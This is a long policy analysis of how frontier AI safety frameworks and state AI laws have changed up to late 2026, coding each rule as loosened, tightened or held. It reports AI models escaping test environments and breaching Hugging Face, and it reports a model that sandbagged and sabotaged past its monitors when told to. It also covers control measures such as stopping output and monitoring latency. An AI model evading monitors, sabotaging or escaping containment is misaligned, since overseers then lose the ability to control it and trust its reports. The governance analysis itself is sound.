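OpenAI might well have paused for two weeks even without the Astra findings, so the pause is weaker evidence about the Critical rule than it first appears. In August the company gave both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra findings as reasons for slowing down, but in September it described the pause as a response to the incident, in which Astra played no part.

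The incident also exposed a gap in the framework's safeguards for research environments. For models below the Critical threshold, version 2 concentrates on deployment and requires mainly security controls during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach.

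### Was there a Critical standard?

Version 2 contains several pages of example safeguards and a detailed list of security controls for the High level. It has no equivalent for Critical, so OpenAI had to write a standard before the halt could end.

The nearest thing OpenAI published before the release is a short passage in the post of 1 September. It says that, for a model with Astra's abilities, safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing new attacks on hardened critical systems or carrying out full attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative, in development and after release. The company must hold the model to "a very high standard for alignment", meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend.

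These are aims rather than a standard in the usual sense. The passage does not define "robustly", for example, or set a limit on how many attempts at misuse may succeed. The same post reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in tests designed to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. Other layers of protection might have stopped the remaining 8.5%. Without a pass mark, readers can't tell whether 91.5% was comfortable or marginal.

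The August posts are more precise about monitoring. OpenAI required automated monitoring of all Astra activity that involved tools, and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they had to pause the activity. Together the posts give a fair idea of OpenAI's requirements, but these are scattered across blog posts instead of being in the framework. The fullest statement appeared two days before the release and four days after the large run restarted. OpenAI may have had a complete internal standard by then, and Version 2 required it only to specify the safeguards, not to publish them.

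The new framework has not appeared either. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it "will evolve" the old one, which Constantin and others reported as a rewrite. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. It added that the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November OpenAI rated its next major model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the existing High and Critical scale. Version 2 therefore still seems to be in force in early December, three months after the first model reached the level that the update was supposed to precede. OpenAI had called the update an expectation rather than a commitment, so it broke no rule by missing it, but it had had 16 months to write the update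 when the warning about Astra came.

### Did the rule work?

One argument that the framework worked is that OpenAI acted when it could not rule out Critical capabilities, without waiting for proof, and told the public within a day of reaching that conclusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

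The slowdown also brought what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models being monitored. It released Astra with limits on the model's most dangerous abilities, a safeguard it had recognised as legitimate as early as 2023. OpenAI would probably not have done all this while racing Anthropic and Google if it did not take its framework seriously.

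Critics can reply that OpenAI did not carry out the halt that the rule required. It paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. It also restarted the large run before it had decided whether Astra was Critical. That run was meant to produce later versions of Astra, so OpenAI was training a successor to a model that might already have exceeded the company's highest threshold.

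OpenAI's best defence is a literal reading of the text. Version 2 ties the halt to reaching the Critical threshold, and OpenAI did not find that Astra had reached it until 1 September. In the same post, it declared the safeguards sufficient. Officially, then, Astra was never both Critical and inadequately protected, so the halt never applied.

This defence would make the rule nearly useless, because a developer could always avoid a halt by leaving the finding open until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI had good reasons to keep testing in August, including the need for expert assessments, and nothing suggests that it delayed the finding on purpose. But a company with worse motives could follow the same sequence. The 2023 version was harder to avoid this way, because its limit on development also covered models that OpenAI forecast would become critical. Version 2 requires extra safeguards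 for such models, but requires a halt only when a model reaches the threshold.

The safeguards also had a weakness in monitoring. OpenAI reported that Astra respected security restrictions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but that it was harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Under version 2, the case for a High or Critical model's safeguards must hold up against any ability or tendency to undermine them that OpenAI discovers. This requirement covers Astra's ability to evade the monitors, even though it did so mainly when instructed to. Astra's better behaviour in alignment tests is reassuring, but it does not show that the monitors would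 catch misbehaviour those tests missed.

The most important evidence that would help to settle the dispute is a dated record of when OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards and what training of Astra took place between 7 August and that date. OpenAI respected the halt in substance if the only work in that period was safety research and testing, but not if it was training the model to be more capable. Such a record should exist, because version 2 requires the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning.

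It would also help to know whether OpenAI set the effectiveness thresholds for its safeguards before or after it saw Astra's results. Version 2 requires a threshold for each safeguard, so the Safeguards Report should contain them. Finally, outside experts could test whether the safeguards still work when the model tries to evade its monitors. OpenAI's new embedded assessors might be able to examine some of this, although researchers told NPR that they doubted the programme would be enough (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

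On the published evidence, OpenAI achieved much of the rule's purpose but did not follow its plain wording. It added serious protections before the release, but instead of halting development, it paused only the work that failed certain security checks. The rule is therefore coded as "loosened". The code would change to "held" if records showed that no capability training took place in August.

### After Astra

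OpenAI's later decisions were stricter. It had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is stronger evidence of restraint than the Astra delay, because OpenAI gave up a planned release instead of postponing one by a few weeks.

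It is harder to say whether the framework caused the decision. Its thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour. But a Critical model also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour, and version 2 lists good alignment as one of them. If GPT-6.1 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, like the models before and after it, a poor alignment result could have meant that it lacked a required safeguard.

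In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company had changed its safeguards since July. It divides a model's life into research, employee use and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors everything they do, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and output stops automatically if the system fails. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

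OpenAI has used these controls at least once. Its monitors caught a research model that had gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This was closer to a real halt than anything OpenAI announced in August, although no capability threshold triggered it. The incident also showed that the barriers can still fail. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI on the day the November account came out, over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped from test environments.

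So OpenAI's practice has become stricter while the text of its Preparedness Framework has stayed the same. The opposite happened with psychiatric referrals in Oregon, where the wording became stricter but doctors used the safeguard less. Stricter practice adds protection, but OpenAI could relax it without amending a public document, and outsiders might not notice. The framework also no longer describes what the company does, which matters because OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach when it published a separate document on legal compliance in May.

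The halt rule may soon be tested again. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, meaning it helps each researcher about as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. One way to reach Critical is for each generation of models to arrive in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. This threshold is much higher than the doubling in Anthropic's policy. But under version 2 OpenAI would have to halt if it reached Critical without specified safeguards, whereas Anthropic has already declared its own threshold met and has no comparable duty to stop.

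### Outcome codes

The coding compares each rule with its first version and counts OpenAI's practice as well as its text, so safeguards during development are coded as tightened even though the framework does not yet include most of them. The High rule, however, is coded from its wording alone. This leaves out a watchdog's complaint that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it treated as High in cybersecurity, without all the safeguards that version 2 required.

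| Rule | Original form | Position in December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment of High models | Only if safeguards bring the score down to medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Replaced |
| Development of Critical models | Only if safeguards bring the score down to high; covers forecasts | Halt until safeguards are specified; only some work paused for Astra | Loosened |
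| Framework update before any Critical model | Expected, 2025 | Announced in August 2026, apparently not yet published | Deferred |
| Critical threshold, cybersecurity | Exploits flaws across all software | Exploits flaws in many hardened critical systems | Tightened |
| Critical threshold, biology and chemistry | Three routes | Two routes | Loosened |
| Persuasion | Tracked, with thresholds | Outside the framework | Loosened |
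| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, with thresholds | Research category | Loosened |
| Self-replication | Counted as critical | Research category | Loosened |
| Written case for safeguards | Score after mitigation | Safeguards Report | Tightened |
| Safeguards during development | Mainly security against theft | Isolation, monitoring and reviews between stages | Tightened |
| Capability tests during training | At each doubling of effective compute | If forecasts justify them | Loosened |
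| Independent checks of test results | Required | When OpenAI considers them warranted and feasible | Loosened |
| Safety drills | At least yearly | Deprioritized | Loosened |
| Response to careless competitors | No provision for lower safeguards | May lower safeguards on three conditions; not invoked for Astra | Loosened |
| Evidence for amendments | Summary for and against | Not required | Loosened |
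| Final decisions | Chief executive; board can reverse | Same | Held |

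## Google DeepMind, xAI and other developers

Anthropic and OpenAI each weakened a rule about stopping while strengthening some related rules. Google DeepMind has done much the same. xAI dropped several commitments between the draft and final versions of its framework. Most other developers never made a firm commitment that they could later weaken.

### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published in May 2024, set seven capability thresholds covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, and models that can rent computers to run copies of themselves. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. If a model neared a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development,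 but even this first version let it add protocols, such as more precise tests, instead of stopping.

| | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Hold, or add protocols | May hold | No mention of a hold | No mention of a hold |
| Lower AI research threshold | Algorithms improve 3 times as fast, for example | AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate, for example | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Same |
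| Security at weapons and cyber thresholds | No level assigned | RAND level 2 | RAND level 2 | Level "2+" |
| Role of rivals' behaviour | None | Adoption of the framework "may depend" on it | Can count in release and security decisions | Same |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) made the hold optional, and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) dropped it. An internal body must still find the risk acceptable before a model that has crossed a threshold goes on general release, but the framework no longer describes a halt to development. This is erosion, because Google DeepMind offered no evidence that the hold was unneeded. The practical loss may be small, because the company had planned to implement the first version by early 2025 and published the second at that time.

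Version 2.0 also dropped the threshold for self-replication, on the grounds that a new section on models that deliberately undermine human control covered most of the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI downgraded self-replication within a few months, so the three companies may have learned the same thing or copied one another.

Version 3.0 made Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research less precise by removing its only number, although Google DeepMind (2025) described the new version as having "sharpened" its thresholds. Nobody could check progress against the word "substantially" in the way that METR could check Anthropic's progress against a threshold of two.

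Other changes made the framework stricter. Version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation and required a safety review before Google began large-scale internal use of a model that had passed the AI research thresholds. It also changed how help with cyberattacks was measured. Version 2.0 had used the AI tools of 2024 as the baseline for one of its two cyber thresholds. Version 3.0 used a world without generative AI, so more of a model's help counts towards the threshold.

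Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) raised the recommended security for the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds to Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic narrowed the insider threats that its own standard covered.

Version 3.1 also introduced two "tracked" levels, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that can evade basic oversight. These levels trigger a proportionate response to harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes them but points out that the framework never explains where "significant" ends and "severe" begins. Version 3.1 has no equivalent of version 3.0's illustrative level for models that could undermine human control even while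 someone monitored their reasoning.

Each version has seven levels in total, so a simple count would suggest that nothing had changed.

*Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026. A week later, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Google, like OpenAI, was more cautious in practice than its written rule about stopping required.

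### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental. Critics, including a group of British parliamentarians, accused the company of breaking public pledges to be open about safety testing.

The complaint is stronger against those pledges than against Google DeepMind's framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found no commitment in the framework to publish test results. The version in force at the time required a safety review only before "general availability", defined as release for production use without significant restrictions. The company could therefore release a model to many people without a review by calling it experimental.

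Version 3.0 largely closed this gap by extending the review to all external deployments. Version 3.1 lets the company skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if an internal body accepts the risk. This exception is much narrower than one covering all experimental releases.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final one in August. Between the two, it released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final version left them out. The draft also committed xAI to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final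 version, xAI "may" notify law enforcement and the commitment to outside testing is gone.

The draft was not binding, so these changes resemble the removal of the High Court judge's role from the assisted-dying bill for England and Wales, which was not yet law. But the timing is worse, because xAI dropped the cyber thresholds after one of its models had exceeded them.

The final framework did set a numerical limit on lying. xAI would deploy a system only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's beliefs and then tests whether it will contradict them under pressure. The limit is generous, even though MASK's questions are designed to provoke lies and a 50% rate does not mean that half of a model's ordinary answers are lies.

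xAI reported a rate of about 72% for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model it released in the same month. It reasoned that people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant, so the result mattered less. That is a sensible point about MASK, which does not test whether a model admits that its code failed. But the limit had no exception for coding models, and xAI did not replace it with a test of honesty in coding. The company had narrowed the rule's scope without changing its text.

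Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, passed with a rate of 49% in its reasoning mode. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the result by about three percentage points in either direction, so a repeat with different questions of the same kind might well have put it over the limit. If xAI had allowed for this with a margin of safety, requiring a score below 45% rather than 50%, Grok 4.1 would have failed.

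The choice of test matters as much as the limit. MASK counts evasive answers separately from lies, so a developer could lower the lying rate by training a model to dodge questions. Adding an instruction to be honest can also lower the rate without changing the underlying model. A numerical limit is easier to check than "sufficiently minimize", but it protects people only if the developer can't choose which models it covers or how to run the test.

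### Twelve frameworks compared

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its decisions. The researchers scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%. They gave vague language such as "may consider" lower scores than firm commitments.

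| Developer | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. A developer that copied the best existing rule on every criterion would score 51%, so developers could at least write much stronger commitments, though these may be harder to keep. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score came from a company outside the five leading developers, and such a company can promise a lot with little sacrifice if its models are unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold.

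The low scores help explain why erosion is most visible at Anthropic and OpenAI, because a framework that says a company "may consider" pausing is hard to weaken further. When the researchers wrote, another six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published the frameworks they had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit.

The study also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation, based on framework updates that xAI and Google DeepMind made during the research. Google DeepMind reduced its list of evidence for reviewing safeguards after release to "post-market monitoring" and replaced the names of three internal oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". The researchers acknowledge that a company's practice may not have changed when its text did. They contrast these revisions with Anthropic's version 3.0, which weakened a larger commitment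 but came with a long public explanation.

This part of the study is useful evidence that unexplained weakening happens, but it can't show the overall direction of change because it lists only changes that lowered a score. It therefore leaves out Google DeepMind's new manipulation threshold. It also presents benchmarking against rivals as new in version 3.0, although under version 2.0 adoption of the whole framework could already depend on other developers. A phrase about competitors that the study puts in quotation marks does not appear in version 3.0.

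The scores call for some caution. They measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still included the commitment to pause that the company later dropped. The paper has been through several versions, and some of its figures disagree. The summary gives the best achievable score as 54% and the results section gives 51%, because they use different ceilings for risk analysis (39% and 28%). These problems do not change the finding that most frameworks commit their companies to very little.

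### Judging risk against rivals

Competitor clauses are common. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), counted thirteen published frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to the risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors already offer.

Anthropic and OpenAI said outright that they might lower their safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones. Google DeepMind can treat rivals' weaker safeguards as a reason to release a model, and can accept weaker security if it matches what others use for similar models. Microsoft compares its models with available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon compares its own with public research and existing tools, which might include other models.

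Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. If two companies release models that could each help someone build the same weapon, the scenario could occur with either model alone. On a literal reading, neither model is then critical, even though the two releases made the attack possible.

Williams and colleagues agree that relaxing safeguards seems reasonable if an attacker could avoid them by using another model, but they doubt that a company can establish the facts needed to justify doing so. The company would have to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, but rivals keep some of their protections secret. It would also have to show that lowering its own safeguards would not raise the total risk.

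To illustrate that last condition, suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month to misuse each of two equally capable models. Developer A blocks 95% of attempts and developer B blocks 90%, so 50 succeed with A's model and 100 with B's. If A lowers its standard to match B's, the total rises from 150 to 200.

If attackers could switch freely, all 2,000 attempts would already go to B's model, and 200 would succeed whatever A did. A's stricter safeguards would protect nobody, and lowering them would do no harm. The argument for competitor clauses therefore depends on attackers knowing which model is weaker and being able to move to it easily. Williams and colleagues question both assumptions. They add that an attacker may gain more from using two models together than from either alone.

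The argument is even weaker for other kinds of harm. People who receive dangerous medical advice from a chatbot did not seek out the least safe one, so the harm grows with the number of users exposed. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

A developer that matches a rival's safeguards goes no lower than the rival's standard, but misjudging that standard can push both developers lower. Suppose A and B each block 95% of misuse attempts, and each may lower its safeguards only if it stays one percentage point stricter than the other. If each underestimates the other's blocking rate by three points because it can't see all of the other's protections, both could drop to 93% while believing they had followed the rule.

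| Step | Rival's actual rate | Rival's estimated rate | New rate | Successful attempts, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 95% for both | 100 |
| A lowers | 95% | 92% | 93% | 120 |
| B lowers | 93% | 90% | 91% | 160 |
| A lowers | 91% | 88% | 89% | 200 |
| B lowers | 89% | 86% | 87% | 240 |

After four steps, successful attempts have more than doubled, and each developer still believes it is the stricter one. If their estimates had been accurate, neither would have lowered its safeguards. This is van der Burg's spiral, which a promise to stay safer than competitors does not prevent unless someone can check how safe those competitors are. Developers could reduce the danger by letting the same outside evaluator test both sets of safeguards before either one lowers its own.

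Williams and colleagues note that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers. AI developers can use this kind of argument because they mostly decide for themselves whether to accept it.

### Outcome codes

The codes for Google DeepMind are based on a comparison of the first relevant version of its framework with version 3.1. The change to the AI research threshold counts as a replacement because the new threshold is vaguer and could turn out to be stricter or laxer than the old one. The code for xAI's limit on lying is based on how xAI applied it.

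| Rule | Original form | Later position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: safeguards not ready | Hold, or add protocols | No mention of a hold | Loosened |
| Google DeepMind: testing schedule | Aimed for every sixfold rise in compute and three months of fine-tuning | Before first release and after significant gains in capability | Loosened |
| Google DeepMind: AI research threshold | Numerical example | No number | Replaced |
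| Google DeepMind: self-replication | Own threshold | Dropped, partly covered elsewhere | Loosened |
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | No threshold | Exploratory threshold | Tightened |
| Google DeepMind: security at weapons and cyber thresholds | RAND level 2, 2025 | Level 2+ | Tightened |
| Google DeepMind: safety review before release | General availability only, 2025 | External releases, with an exception for low-risk ones | Tightened |
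| Google DeepMind: comparison with rivals | None | Can justify release or weaker security | Loosened |
| xAI: capability thresholds | In the draft | Absent from the final version | Loosened before adoption |
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | Promised in the draft | No commitment | Loosened before adoption |
| xAI: limit on lying | Below 50% on MASK | Not applied to a coding model | Loosened |
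| Meta: critical threshold | Model must "uniquely enable" the harm | Same in October 2025 | Held |

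## Thresholds in AI law

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework at any time, which is an argument for putting thresholds in law. Statutes have made the largest developers publish their rules and let governments penalise them for breaking those rules. But legislators removed the strictest duties before those duties had any practical effect, and under the California and New York laws, developers still write their own capability thresholds.

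### Compute thresholds

An AI law first has to define which models it covers. Testing every model for dangerous abilities would be slow, so legislators have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For a standard language model, a good approximation is

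operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations. That is just over the 10²⁶ threshold in California's and New York's laws. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵.

When a model crosses a compute threshold, its developer takes on certain duties, such as testing or reporting, but crossing the threshold does not show that the model is dangerous.

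A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace has continued, the compute needed has halved 4.75 times in the 38 months from October 2023, when the US government adopted the 10²⁶ figure, to December 2026. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would now need about 3.7 × 10²⁴, or one twenty-seventh as many. It would fall outside both American laws and below the EU's threshold.

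The estimate is uncertain, with a range of five to 14 months per halving. Even at 14 months, the same model would now need about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a sixth of the American threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation, which gives the small model abilities one would not expect from its own compute.

A fixed compute threshold still covers the most capable models, because leading developers keep using more compute, but it does not cover developers who reach the same abilities a few years later with far less. This gap matters a lot if the danger depends on what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with newer models. A model that could help someone build a weapon in 2023 can still do so in 2026, whoever trained it. The protection shrinks even if nobody rewrites, reinterprets or breaks the rule, and only updating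 the threshold can prevent that.

### The executive order of 2023

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. The order did not restrict what developers could build or release.

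President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Another order three days later described earlier AI policies as barriers to American innovation. The claim that these policies hinder innovation isn't evidence that the government didn't need the reports, so the revocation counts as erosion. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, so it is about as secure as a company policy that the chief executive can change.

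### California's two bills

California's first attempt was SB 1047 of 2024, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire independent auditors every year. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

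Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not address it. SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

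SB 53 never banned the release of dangerous models, and it lost several protections as it moved through the legislature. The main changes below come from *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from the week of the final votes.

| | Mid-2025 draft | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly, from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
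| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Power to adjust which developers the law covers | Attorney General | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

The committee explains that these amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. The biggest loss is probably the audit requirement. The draft had delayed it until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, and legislators could have kept that delay instead of dropping the requirement.

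Legislators also narrowed several kinds of "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state, to cases that cause actual harm. Loss of control of a model now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Within a year, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026. Nobody appears to have been hurt in the July break-in. It might still have qualified under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if it also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It is therefore unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report it.

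A month later OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, pointed out that such rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that cannot easily afford them, though he thought the rules might still be needed. Safety and protection from competition are both plausible motives, and OpenAI had already paid for much of what it was proposing.

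### What SB 53 fixes and what it leaves open

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it since 1 January 2026. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, decides whether to release a model and uses outside assessors. The law doesn't specify the thresholds or safeguards, so a developer could set a threshold that no model will reach for years and still comply.

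The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. No official has to approve the change, and the justification need not include evidence that the old protection was unnecessary. A developer could apparently work under a weaker rule for up to a month before the public learned of it.

The law therefore penalises a developer for breaking a rule but not for weakening it. This is still an improvement on voluntary frameworks, because a developer that finds a rule inconvenient has to amend it openly or risk a lawsuit. But that risk is small, because only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large.

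SB 53 is stricter than many frameworks on comparisons with rivals. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information that is already public, but only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot use the exception merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers. However, the law does not stop a developer from putting a competitor clause in its framework.

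### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law lost its protections in two stages. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March, required yearly independent audits and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. Fines could reach 5% of what a developer had spent on training compute, or 15% for repeat violations.

The version the legislature passed in June had no audits and no section on employees, and it capped fines at $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits to later amendments, but the New York State Senate's text shows that they were removed before the bill passed. The June version kept the bill's most important rule, which barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk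 of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. "Deploying" a model included using it inside the company for purposes other than development and testing.

Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's text with a near copy of California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got* (2025) describes how legislators won back some of what they had lost. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it, and she signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after her first signature, so it may technically have been in force for about a week.

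The final version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no ban on deploying dangerous models, and it cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also drops a rule that covered distilled models, so the law no longer addresses one of the main ways to get around a compute threshold. The June version identified large developers by their spending on computing, but the final version uses revenue, which excludes a company that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue.

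Some of New York's terms are stricter than California's. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the duty applies once they reasonably believe that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which might let New York tighten the law without a new vote. Assembly member Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, said the result showed that California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

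Even so, California's law became the reason to remove New York's strictest rule, much as looser laws in other Australian states became the reason to amend Victoria's. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The federal government could also override both laws. A Trump executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

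### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

SB 53 had its first public test five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first OpenAI model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by skipping safeguards its framework required.

The dispute was about protections against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research. The framework lists these protections among the safeguards for a model with High cyber capability that a company uses widely in its own work. OpenAI did not claim to have met that standard. It wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its internal monitoring, which reviewed the model's activity only after the fact, would not be adequate for the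 formal safeguards report.

OpenAI argued instead that the requirement did not apply. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that readers could take it to require the safeguards for any High cyber model used internally. The company said it had meant to require them only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

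OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, because a model that can hack but cannot pursue a plan for long is less likely to succeed at sabotage. The company also disclosed its interpretation.

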